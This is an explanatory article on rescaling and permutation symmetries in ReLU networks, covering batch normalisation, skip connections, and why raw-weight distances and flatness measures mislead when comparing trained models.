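# Rescaling symmetries in ReLU networks and the comparison of trained models by their weights

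## Why does a ReLU network have no unique set of weights?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. In a feedforward network, the simplest design, an input passes through a sequence of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, a hidden unit is a channel, the output of one filter at every position.

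A network's weights and biases together are its parameters, usually written θ. They determine the function f_θ, which gives the network's output for every possible input. Different parameters can give the same function, so subtracting one saved model's parameters from another's does not reliably measure how much the two functions differ. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, treat the step from θ to f_θ as a map from parameters to functions. For ReLU networks, this map sends whole continuous families of parameters to a single function.

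ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) argued in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* for using it instead of the S-shaped hyperbolic tangent (tanh), and found that it trained deep networks equally well or better.

A very small ReLU network is enough to show the problem. Network A has two inputs, two hidden units, no biases and one output:

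f(x) = 1·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₁)

Unit 1 has incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 1. Unit 2 has incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 2. The output is the sum of the two units' contributions, so at x = (1, 1) it is 7 + 2 = 9.

### Rescaling one unit

ReLU is positively homogeneous, meaning that ReLU(az) = a ReLU(z) for every a > 0. If z is positive, so is az, and both sides equal az. If z is zero or negative, so is az, and both sides are 0. The identity fails for negative a. For example, with a = −1 and z = 1, the left side is 0 and the right side is −1.

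Now take a hidden unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight v. Its contribution to the next layer is v·ReLU(w·x + b). Multiply w and b by a positive number a, and divide v by the same number. The contribution becomes

(v/a)·ReLU(aw·x + ab) = (v/a)·a·ReLU(w·x + b) = v·ReLU(w·x + b),

which is what it was before, for every input x. The bias has to go along with the weights, since otherwise a would not factor out of the sum. If the unit feeds several units in the next layer, every one of its outgoing weights is divided by a. This operation is a rescaling.

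Network B is network A with unit 1 rescaled by 10. Network C is network A with unit 1's outgoing weight set to 0 and everything else unchanged.

| | Unit 1, incoming | Unit 1, outgoing | Unit 2, incoming | Unit 2, outgoing | Output at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 9 |
| B | (30, 40) | 0.1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 9 |
| C | (3, 4) | 0 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |

A and B give the same output at (1, 1) because 0.1 × 70 is 7, and by the argument above they agree at every other input too. C computes a different function, although its weights are much closer to A's than B's are. C still matches A and B at some inputs. At (1, −1), for example, the sum inside unit 1 is negative in all three networks, so the unit gives 0 and each network outputs 2.

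Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, checked the identity on a trained network with 20 hidden units. Terin rescaled the units with 200 sets of random positive factors and compared the network's outputs on test inputs before and after. For every set, the average difference was at most about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the symmetry held up to rounding error.

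### The rule for a deep network

When hidden layers follow one another, a weight between two of them is an outgoing weight of one unit and an incoming weight of another, so both units' factors act on it. Choose a positive number λ_j for every hidden unit j, and set λ = 1 for every input and every output. Then:

- multiply the weight from unit i to unit j by λ_j/λ_i;
- multiply the bias of unit j by λ_j.

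Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, give the rule in this form and treat it as well known. To see why it works, follow the signal layer by layer. Let h_i be the output of unit i in the original network, and suppose that in the new network this output is λ_i h_i. That is true at the input, where λ = 1. Unit j in the next layer then receives

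Σ_i (λ_j/λ_i) w_ij · λ_i h_i + λ_j b_j = λ_j (Σ_i w_ij h_i + b_j).

The λ_i cancel, and because the ReLU is positively homogeneous, unit j's output is λ_j h_j. The same step repeats up to the last layer, where λ = 1, so the network's outputs are unchanged. Anything computed from them, such as class probabilities, is also unchanged. λ must be 1 at the inputs and outputs because rescaling the inputs would change the data and rescaling the outputs would change the function.

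Glorot and colleagues noted a layer-wide version in 2011, as a possible drawback of the rectifier. They divide all the weights of layer i by one number α_i and adjust the biases to match, which leaves the function unchanged as long as the α's multiply to 1. In the notation above, this is the case where all units of a layer share one λ. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) define the rescaling of a single unit and call two sets of weights "rescaling equivalent" if a sequence of such operations turns one into the other. Later that year, in *Symmetry-invariant optimization in deep networks*, Badrinarayanan, Mishra and Cipolla (2015) worked out the compensation for layers with pooling. The definition in *Path-SGD* applies to any one unit, although they describe that paper as handling only a single scale factor.

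Pooling replaces several neighbouring values with their maximum or average. If those values are all multiplied by the same positive factor, the result is multiplied by it too. For example, the maximum of az₁ and az₂ is a times the maximum of z₁ and z₂. Rescaling therefore carries through pooling only if the merged values share a factor. Badrinarayanan and colleagues pool across pairs of neighbouring units, so a layer of eight units has only four free factors. An ordinary convolutional network pools over positions within one channel, so each channel keeps its own factor. *Flat oceans* (2026) makes this argument for channels with average pooling.

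Neyshabur and colleagues studied rescaling because networks that compute the same function can train very differently. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. Rescaling that shrinks a weight increases that effect, so the shrunken weight takes larger steps. For example, one gradient step of size 0.01 on all six weights, in the direction that raises the output at (1, 1), takes network A's output there from 9 to about 9.6 and network B's from 9 to about 58. Almost all of B's increase comes from the outgoing weight of unit 1, which jumps from 0.1 to 0.8. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 4,000 units from ordinary starting weights and from a randomly rescaled copy that computed the same function. Training from the rescaled copy went far worse.

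### Which activation functions allow it

The argument relies only on ReLU's positive homogeneity, so it applies to any activation function with that property, such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. For the power z^d, dividing the outgoing weights by a^d compensates for multiplying the incoming weights by a.

Tanh units don't have this rescaling symmetry. Tanh never exceeds 1, so tanh(10) is almost exactly 1 while 10·tanh(1) is about 7.6, and no fixed factor on the outgoing weights corrects the difference for all inputs. But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the sign of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Each tanh unit therefore has two equivalent sets of weights, while a ReLU unit has infinitely many. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025),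 a survey of such symmetries, lists both positive scalings and sign flips.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, asked a more general question: which linear changes to the inputs of a layer of activation functions can a linear change to its outputs undo? If the activation function is the identity, any invertible mixing of units will do. For practically any nonlinear activation function, they prove, only two operations remain, namely reordering the units and multiplying each by a factor. Which factors work depends on the function:

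| Activation function | Factors allowed for one unit |
|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | any positive number |
| z^d | any number except 0 |
| tanh | 1 and −1 |
| sigmoid, GELU | 1 only |

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. Reed and Marks (1999) point out in their textbook *Neural Smithing* that sigmoid(z) = 1 − sigmoid(−z), so a sign flip works if the biases in the next layer absorb the leftover constant. Godfrey and colleagues consider only linear compensation, which excludes this symmetry because it leaves those biases unchanged. GELU, a smooth function that resembles ReLU, is close to positively homogeneous for large inputs but not near zero, so it lacks the exact symmetry. For inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, Godfrey and colleagues estimate that the typical error from treating GELU as homogeneous is roughly 0.127a when the factor a is large.

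They also tested the ReLU result on a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They altered the weights and biases of one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Retraining recovered much more of the lost accuracy when the alteration was a random reordering and rescaling of the channels than when it was a random rotation that mixed them. This fits the theory, since the next layer's weights can cancel a rescaling exactly but cannot in general cancel a rotation applied before a ReLU.

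### Counting the freedom

Each hidden unit has its own independent free scale. Network A has two hidden units, so its six weights belong to a two-dimensional family of weight settings that all compute the same f. Grigsby and colleagues work through a slightly larger case with one input, two hidden units and one output, which has seven parameters including biases and also applies a ReLU to the output. For a typical choice of parameters in which both hidden units matter, the function is a line with two bends, and five numbers describe it completely: the positions of the bends, two slopes and a vertical offset. The remaining 7 − 5 = 2 dimensions are the two free scales.

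In general, a network with W parameters and W′ hidden units has at most W − W′ independent directions in which a small change of parameters alters the function. The MNIST network above has 8,000 free scales among about 19 million weights, or about 0.04 per cent. But each scale can take any positive value, and changing it rescales every weight into and out of its unit.

The order of the units within a hidden layer is also arbitrary. The next layer receives a weighted sum of their outputs, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so swapping two units along with their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. This permutation symmetry holds for any activation function, as long as every unit in the layer uses the same one. A layer of H units has H! = H × (H−1) × … × 1 orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten units. Reed and Marks count 3.7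 billion equivalent weight settings for a layer of ten tanh units, because sign flips multiply the number of orderings by 2¹⁰. With several hidden layers the counts multiply, and the number of orderings for a single layer of 4,000 units has more than 12,000 digits.

Reordering the units in a layer gives a large but finite number of equivalent weight settings, while rescaling them gives a continuous range. For one layer of d₁ units, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) describes rescaling as d₁ independent positive factors and reordering as a discrete redundancy of size d₁!. A rescaling factor can be arbitrarily close to 1, such as 1.001, so the weights can change gradually from one version of a function to another without changing the output. Reordering jumps from one setting to another, and the settings in between usually compute something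 else. It also only moves the weights around, so a histogram of the layer's weights stays the same, while rescaling changes their values.

The equivalence class of a set of weights contains every set reachable from it by rescaling and reordering. Network A's class contains every network with one hidden unit of incoming weights (3a, 4a) and outgoing weight 1/a, and another of incoming weights (b, 0) and outgoing weight 2/b, for any positive a and b and in either order. Network B is the member with a = 10 and b = 1. Network C is not in the class, because its output at (1, 1) is 2, which differs from A's. Two networks can also compute the same function and lie in different classes. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that some parameter settings allow other changes that preserve the function but are neither rescalings nor reorderings.

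## What do batch normalisation and skip connections change?

In a plain ReLU network, each hidden unit has one free scale, and any change to its incoming weights needs a matching change to its outgoing weights. Many image-recognition networks also contain batch normalisation layers, which give a unit a second free scale that needs no matching change in the next layer. Many also contain skip connections, which add a layer's output back in a few layers later and remove some of the freedom to rescale.

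### What batch normalisation computes

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the method to speed up training. Their layer sits between a unit's weighted sum and its ReLU. During training the network processes examples in small groups called batches, and the layer treats each hidden unit separately:

1. Collect the unit's weighted sums z₁, …, z_m over the m examples in the batch.
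2. Compute their mean μ and variance σ².
3. Replace each z with (z − μ)/√(σ² + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Multiply the result by a gain γ and add a shift β. Training adjusts both numbers along with the weights.

The unit needs no bias, because step 3 subtracts any constant and β takes over the job.

Unit 1 of network A has incoming weights (3, 4). For a batch of inputs (2, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (2, −1), its weighted sums are 10, −4, 4 and 2. Their mean is 3 and their variance is 25, so (ignoring ε) step 3 gives 1.4, −1.4, 0.2 and −0.2. With a gain of 2 and a shift of 1, the ReLU receives 3.8, −1.8, 1.4 and 0.6.

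Multiplying the weights by 10 changes the sums to 100, −40, 40 and 20, with mean 30 and standard deviation 50, but step 3 gives the same four numbers as before. The same happens for every factor a > 0, because (az − aμ)/(aσ) = (z − μ)/σ, so the next layer does not have to change. Ioffe and Szegedy noted this identity in their original paper as one reason why the method tolerates large training steps.

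At inference, a trained network has to give an answer for a single input, without a batch. Ioffe and Szegedy therefore replace the batch mean and variance with fixed values estimated from the training data, such as running averages. A saved model stores these statistics with its weights, and they are correct only for the weights' original scale. Suppose unit 1 has a stored mean of 3 and a stored variance of 25. At x = (1, 1) its sum is 7, step 3 gives (7 − 3)/5 = 0.8, and the ReLU receives 2 × 0.8 + 1 = 2.6. If the weights are multiplied by 10 and the statistics stay the same, step 3 gives (70 − 3)/5 = 13.4 and the ReLU receives 27.8. To keep the function the same when the weights are multiplied by a, the stored mean has to be multiplied by a and the stored variance by a².

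The constant ε makes the invariance approximate even in training. With ε = 0.00001, a common setting, it barely affects a variance of 25. But if the weights of unit 1 shrink by a factor of 10,000, the variance falls to 0.00000025, far below ε, and the 1.4 in the example drops to about 0.22. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, restore exact invariance by letting the constant grow with the squared size of the weights. They expect the standard constant to matter only in extreme cases, since the variance is usually large.

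### Two free scales for one unit

A unit with batch normalisation has incoming weights w, stored statistics, a gain γ, a shift β and outgoing weights v. Two independent operations leave its contribution unchanged:

- multiply w by any a > 0, the stored mean by a and the stored variance by a²;
- multiply γ and β by any b > 0 and divide v by b.

The second operation is an ordinary rescaling, with the gain and shift in place of the incoming weights and bias. Here is unit 1 at x = (1, 1) with outgoing weight 1, again ignoring ε:

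| | w | Stored mean, variance | γ, β | v | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4) | 3, 25 | 2, 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| w × 10, statistics matched | (30, 40) | 30, 2500 | 2, 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| w × 10, statistics left alone | (30, 40) | 3, 25 | 2, 1 | 1 | 27.8 |
| γ and β × 10, v ÷ 10 | (3, 4) | 3, 25 | 20, 10 | 0.1 | 2.6 |

There is also a sign flip: negating w, the stored mean and γ together changes nothing.

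In plain ReLU networks, multiplying a unit's incoming weights w by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights v by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. Batch normalisation cancels the change to w, so the unit's contribution falls to a tenth. *Unification of Symmetries Inside Neural Networks* (2024) concludes that a normalisation layer ruins the rescaling symmetry, and Uhlmann (2026), in *Unit-Consistent (UC) Adjoint for GSD and Backprop in Deep Learning Applications*, describes the symmetry as broken or collapsed at such layers. That is true of rescaling w and v, but the unit's gain and shift can still be multiplied by a positive factor if its outgoing weights are divided by the same factor. Arora and colleagues point out that when the next layer also has batch normalisation, multiplying all the gains and shifts of a ReLU layer by one common factor needs no compensation, because the next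 layer cancels it.

At inference there is a simple way to get rid of the first freedom. With fixed statistics the layer is just a linear function of the weighted sum, so it can merge into the weights before it:

w′ = γw/√(σ² + ε),  b′ = β − γμ/√(σ² + ε),

where μ and σ² are now the stored values. The first two rows of the table both give w′ = (1.2, 1.6) and b′ = −0.2. The last row gives (12, 16) and −2 with an outgoing weight of 0.1, which is the ordinary rescaling of a unit with a bias. Scale fixing can also leave the layer in place, as Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, do by multiplying the batch-norm parameters along with the incoming weights.

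### Why training lengthens the weights

The scale of w does not affect the function, but it does affect training. Training reduces a loss L, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and a gradient step subtracts η∇L from the weights, where η is the learning rate. The length, or norm, ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights, so (3, 4) has length 5.

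If L(aw) = L(w) for every a > 0, the loss doesn't change along the direction of w, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives ∇L(aw) = ∇L(w)/a, so the gradient shrinks as the weights grow. This is because a change of fixed size turns a long vector less than a short one.

The 1/a rule holds whether or not the gradient is taken through the batch mean and variance, but the right angle between the gradient and the weights requires differentiating through both. van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, derives the 1/a rule while holding the mean and variance constant, and so does *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025). Ioffe and Szegedy differentiate through them, and report that their model blew up when they computed the normalisation outside the gradient step.

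Since the step is at right angles to w, Pythagoras' theorem gives the new length, as Arora and colleagues prove:

‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖∇L(w)‖².

Plain gradient steps can therefore only lengthen the weights. For example, a step of length 1 from (3, 4) could lead to (2.2, 4.6), which has length about 5.1. This step turns the vector by about 11 degrees. If the weights start at (30, 40) instead, with the same function and learning rate, the gradient is a tenth as long and the vector is ten times as long, so the step turns it by only 0.11 degrees.

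Only the direction of w affects the function, so an update to w changes the function only if it changes that direction. Van Laarhoven writes w as its length times a unit vector and finds that plain gradient descent updates the unit vector with an effective learning rate of η/‖w‖². For Adam and RMSProp, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, the effective rate is η/‖w‖.

This changes the effect of weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, usually to keep the function simple. On weights that feed batch normalisation, shrinking leaves the function unchanged but raises the effective learning rate. Growth from the gradient steps eventually balances this shrinkage. In van Laarhoven's simplified model of this balance, with decay strength λ, the weight vector's length settles at a value proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4). The paper gives the effective learning rate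 as √(η/λ), but substituting that length into η/‖w‖² gives √(ηλ). Only the second version fits the paper's conclusion that the best η is proportional to 1/λ.

Van Laarhoven tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a network of four convolutional layers. Test error was roughly the same for all pairs of η and λ with the same predicted effective rate. When he reset the weights to length 1 after every update, λ had almost no influence, except at large values.

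Later work mostly supports this account. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) measured the effective learning rate of the first layer in a 32-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. Without weight decay, the growing weights reduced this rate tenfold over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data). With weight decay, it stayed roughly constant within each stage of training. Arora and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges for any fixed learning rate on the scale-invariant weights, provided the other parameters get a suitable learning rate, though their proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. According to the review in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025), several groups have since found that the long-run distribution of the weights depends on the product ηλ.

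The formula η/‖w‖² is less exact for the optimisers in common use. Momentum, for instance, adds earlier gradients to the current one, and *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) points out that the combined update need not be at right angles to the current weights. A description based only on the length of the weights can therefore miss part of what happens. Li and Arora (2019) show in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* that gradient descent with momentum but no weight decay still always lengthens scale-invariant weights.

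### How much of a distance is length?

Consider the same unit in two saved models, or checkpoints, with incoming weights w₁ and w₂ of lengths r₁ and r₂ and an angle φ between them. Their squared distance splits into two parts:

‖w₁ − w₂‖² = (r₁ − r₂)² + 2r₁r₂(1 − cos φ).

The first part depends only on the vectors' lengths, which don't affect the function under batch normalisation. The second depends on the angle between them, which does affect the function, but it is also multiplied by the arbitrary lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) are 45 apart but give the same function, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are perpendicular but only about 7 apart.

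Multiplying scale-invariant weights by ρ < 1 makes the gradient 1/ρ times as long, so the step becomes 1/ρ² times as large relative to the weights. An exponentially increasing learning rate can therefore replace weight decay. Li and Arora prove that the two procedures produce the same function at every step, with each weight vector in one run a positive multiple of its counterpart in the other. The proof covers momentum but assumes that all trainable weights are scale-invariant. The weights of an ordinary output layer are not, so Li and Arora rely on earlier evidence that a network performs just as well with a fixed random output layer.

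In one experiment, a 32-layer residual network trained with a learning rate that was multiplied by 1.481 every epoch. The squared length of the weights grew at the same rate. After ten epochs the weights would be about seven times as long as in the matching ordinary run, and after twenty about fifty times. The distance between the weights of matching checkpoints would grow accordingly, although in theory the two networks compute the same function.

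Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, use the same equivalence to test generalisation measures, which are numbers computed from a trained network to predict its performance on new data. Measures sensitive to weight size can grow by orders of magnitude along the exponential run while the test error stays flat.

Ordinary settings can produce a milder version of the effect. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) trained a network with two scale-invariant layers and an ordinary output layer at four strengths of weight decay. The weights of the scale-invariant layers shrank much more than those of the output layer. Two models that differ only in their decay setting can therefore end up far apart in layers where the length of the weights doesn't affect the output. The stored statistics can add to the distance, because the variance grows with the square of the scale. The PyTorch library leaves these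 statistics out of a model's list of parameters but includes them in its saved state, so the measured distance also depends on which of the two is compared.

### Layer and group normalisation

Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation over all the units of a layer for a single input, whereas batch normalisation computes them over a batch for a single unit. Van Laarhoven notes that layer normalisation's output stays the same only if the whole weight matrix is multiplied by one common factor. Suppose three units have weighted sums 1, 2 and 3, which layer normalisation turns into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Multiplying only the first unit's weights by 10 gives sums of 10, 2 and 3, and all three results change, to 1.40, −0.84 and −0.56. Group normalisation divides a layer's channels into groups and normalises each group separately, so the units within a group share a scale.

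| Layer type | Mean and variance taken over | Free scales of the incoming weights | Stored statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | one unit, many inputs | one per unit | yes |
| Group | one group of channels, one input | one per group | no |
| Layer | all units of a layer, one input | one per layer | no |

Layer and group normalisation work the same way in training and at inference, so there are no stored statistics to correct. Batch normalisation removes a unit's bias, but layer normalisation subtracts only the average over the units, so the individual biases remain and must be scaled by the same factor as the weights. If each unit has its own gain and shift and a ReLU follows, every unit still has the second freedom.

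*An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) calls exact scale invariance a strong idealisation for networks with many normalisation layers, because biases, weight decay, skip connections and an unnormalised last layer all break it. Skip connections break it in designs that normalise a layer's input rather than its output. The output is then added to the skip connection before it is normalised, so doubling the layer's weights doubles its contribution to the sum.

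### Skip connections, convolution and pooling

In a residual network, a skip connection adds a block's input x to the output of a short stack of layers F, called the residual branch, so the block computes y = x + F(x). The block adds matching channels, so if a channel is 2 in x and 3 in F(x), it is 5 in y. Multiplying only the 3 by 10 gives 32, and no single factor in the next layer can undo that for every input. Multiplying both by 10 gives 50, which the next layer can undo by dividing by 10. Uhlmann states the general rule that the two terms of an addition and its result must all be scaled by the same factor.

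In a chain of residual blocks, skip connections tie the scales of many layers together. Suppose a layer of 64 channels is followed by four residual blocks of two convolutional layers each, all 64 channels wide and without normalisation. Without skip connections, these nine layers would have 9 × 64 = 576 free scales, provided another layer follows to absorb the last factors. With skip connections, the first layer and the four block outputs must share one set of 64 factors, while the layers inside the blocks keep their own, which leaves 64 + 4 × 64 = 320 free scales. Godfrey and colleagues assume at least one linear layer before the first skip connection and one after the last. The shared factors can enter in the layer before and cancel in the layer after. If the first skip connection started at the network's input, the shared factors would have to be 1.

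The shortcut may have weights of its own. Stock, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Equi-normalization of Neural Networks*, rescale residual networks in which every shortcut is a learned 1 × 1 convolution. Such a shortcut can convert from one set of factors to another, so each block's output gets its own scales again and the example returns to 576. They checked that an 18-layer network gave the same probabilities before and after rescaling. The method doesn't extend to identity shortcuts, which some deeper networks need to train well. Other networks place the two signals side by side instead of adding them, and Uhlmann shows that each signal then keeps its own scale.

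In a convolutional layer, each free scale belongs to a whole channel, so a layer with 64 channels of 56 × 56 positions produces 200,704 numbers but has only 64 free scales. The factor λ_j/λ_i multiplies every weight in the filter that connects channel i to channel j. Stock and colleagues note that this works for any stride (the distance the filter moves between positions) and any padding at the image's edge. Max-pooling within a channel preserves the channel's scale, so if the network then flattens its channels into one long list for a fully connected layer, all the weights applied to channel i must be divided by the same λ_i. Batch normalisation also has one gain and shift per channel, and it computes one mean and variance per channel over all examples and positions.

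*A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) describes a single graph model of ReLU networks that includes all these components and covers most standard image networks.

In a typical residual network with batch normalisation, each convolution feeds a batch normalisation layer before the addition. The filter weights that produce each channel can therefore be rescaled independently, because the layer cancels their scale. The skip connection constrains only the rescaling of the gains and shifts, since the last gain and shift in each branch must be rescaled by the same factor as the other signals added to that channel.

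## What goes wrong when raw weights are compared?

The most direct way to compare two models with the same architecture is to compute the Euclidean distance between their weights, which is the norm of the difference. Networks A and B compute the same function, but they differ by 27 and 36 in the incoming weights of unit 1 and by 0.9 in its outgoing weight, so their distance is √(27² + 36² + 0.9²), or about 45.0. A's weights have norm 5.57, so B is about eight times as far from A as a network with every weight at zero is. Network C differs from A in a single weight, which is 1 in A and 0 in C. Their distance is only 1, but at (1, 1) A outputs 9 and C outputs 2.

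The distance between weights makes B look like an unrelated model and C like a lightly edited copy of A. This is a practical problem for detecting copied models, one of the uses of model comparison that Kutomanov (2026) lists in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*. To disguise a copied network, someone can rescale its units by random factors, which takes almost no compute and doesn't affect its accuracy.

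### No constant repairs the distance

Rescaling unit 1 of network A by a factor a gives a network at distance

√(25(a − 1)² + (1/a − 1)²)

from A. This is 0 at a = 1, about 4,995 at a = 1,000 and about 999 at a = 0.001. It has no upper limit in either direction. Gonon and colleagues state the general result: the distance from a fixed network to the members of an equivalence class can be arbitrarily large, and this holds for the whole family of ℓp norms, of which the Euclidean norm is one.

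A one-sided guarantee might still be useful, namely that the outputs of two networks at an input x never differ by more than some constant times the distance between their weights. Guarantees of this kind exist. Gonon and colleagues cite one for plain fully connected networks with L layers of weights and at most W units per layer. It bounds the difference in output by

(W‖x‖∞ + 1) · W · L² · R^(L−1) · (largest difference in any single weight),

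where ‖x‖∞ is the largest entry of x in absolute value and R is a cap on the size of each layer's weights. Take R to be the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit. For A and C at x = (1, 1), R is 7 and the bound is 168, while the true difference is 7. For A and B, R is 70 and the bound is 60,480, while the true difference is 0.

The constant in such a bound has to grow with the weights. Rescaling unit 1 of network A by 1,000 gives it incoming weights (3000, 4000) and outgoing weight 0.001. The rescaled network is 4,995 away from A in weight space but computes the same function. Setting the outgoing weight to 0 then moves the network by only 0.001, but it changes the function to C's and the output at (1, 1) by 7.

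Gonon and colleagues also consider taking the smallest distance over all rescalings of both networks, but object that it may be hard to compute. Networks A and C show a more basic problem. Rescaling unit 1 by the same factor a in both leaves its incoming weights equal and makes its outgoing weights 1/a and 0. The distance is 1/a, which shrinks towards 0 as a grows, so this measure is 0 even though A and C compute different functions.

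### Other measures taken from the weights

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. Researchers also compare the norms of whole layers, histograms of the weights, and singular values, which are the factors by which a weight matrix stretches its inputs along its principal directions. Here are these measures for the three small networks:

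| Measure | A | B | C | Unchanged by rescaling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from A, all weights | 0 | 45.0 | 1 | no |
| Cosine with A, unit 1's incoming weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes, for the unit's own factor |
| Cosine with A, whole hidden layer | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | no |
| Cosine with A, weights into the output | 1 | 0.92 | 0.89 | no |
| Norm of the hidden layer's weights | 5.1 | 50.0 | 5.1 | no |
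| Largest weight in the histogram | 4 | 40 | 4 | no |
| Singular values of the hidden layer | 5.0 and 0.79 | 50.0 and 0.80 | 5.0 and 0.79 | no |
| Product of the two layers' largest singular values | 11.3 | 100.1 | 10.1 | only if a whole layer shares one factor |

Rescaling a unit does not change the cosine similarity of its incoming weights, because the factor multiplies all of them equally and cancels. The bias has to be included with these weights, since it is multiplied by the same factor. But in a deep network, the weight from unit i to unit j is multiplied by λ_j/λ_i, and only λ_j is common to all of unit j's incoming weights. For example, the output unit's incoming weights are (1, 2) in A and (0.1, 2) in B, and their cosine is 0.92 although A and B compute the same function. The per-unit cosine is therefore reliable in the first hidden layer, whose inputs cannot be rescaled, but in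 deeper layers the scales have to be fixed first. It also ignores outgoing weights, so it does not detect that unit 1 has lost all its influence in C.

Cosine similarity over a whole layer is less reliable than it appears in the table, because the rescaling factors change how much each unit contributes to it. Rescaling unit 2 of network A by 100 lowers the cosine between the old and new hidden-layer weights to 0.24.

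Rescaling can also change the ratios between singular values. The ratio of the largest to the smallest is 6.3 in A and 62.5 in B, so B's hidden layer looks much closer to having a single dominant direction. Only the rank, the number of nonzero singular values, is certain to stay the same. Rescaling can also change which weights are small, so a rule that prunes the smallest weights may remove different ones after rescaling.

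*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the product in the last row of the table as scale-invariant. This is true for the layer-wide rescalings the paper describes, where one layer's factor cancels against the next layer's, but not when units in the same layer have different factors, as in network B.

### Sharp minima that generalise

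Researchers also compare trained networks by the shape of the loss around them. Training ends near a minimum, a set of weights from which small changes do not lower the loss. The minimum is flat if the loss rises little when the weights change, and sharp if it rises a lot. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s that flat minima generalise better to new data. Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2017 with evidence that training on large batches leads to sharper minima and worse test results. The intuition is that new data shift the loss surface slightly, and such a shift raises the loss only a little at a flat minimum.

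Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that flatness depends on the arbitrary scale of the weights. A network with two weights shows why. Let f(x) = v·ReLU(wx), with one training example whose input and correct output are both 1. For positive w, the squared loss is (vw − 1)², so every pair with vw = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function. For three of these pairs, the table gives the largest curvature, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), and the highest loss within a distance of 0.1. The last two columns adjust for scale by measuring each weight's change relative to its own size.

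| (w, v) | Largest curvature | Highest loss within 0.1 | Curvature, adjusted | Highest loss, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0.021 | 4 | 0.021 |
| (3, 1/3) | 18.2 | 0.092 | 4 | 0.021 |
| (0.1, 10) | 200 | 1.00 | 4 | 0.021 |

Dinh and colleagues prove general versions of this for several definitions of flatness. One defines flatness as the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. In a network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither weight layer is all zeros. The proof starts from a small box around the minimum in which the loss barely rises. Rescaling the layer by α moves the box to another place with equally low loss. If the two layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, the box's volume changes by a factor of α^(n₁ − n₂), which can be made arbitrarily large when n₁ and n₂ differ. When they are equal, a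 large enough α moves the box to a place that doesn't overlap the old one, and repeating this gives infinitely many separate boxes of the same volume within the region. All such minima are therefore equally flat by this definition, so it can't be used to rank them.

Rescaling also undermines definitions of flatness based on the Hessian. Rescaling by α divides the curvature in the first layer's weights by α² and multiplies the curvature in the second layer's by α². It can therefore make the largest eigenvalue at any minimum with nonzero curvature arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can enlarge many eigenvalues at once, so ignoring a few steep directions does not solve the problem.

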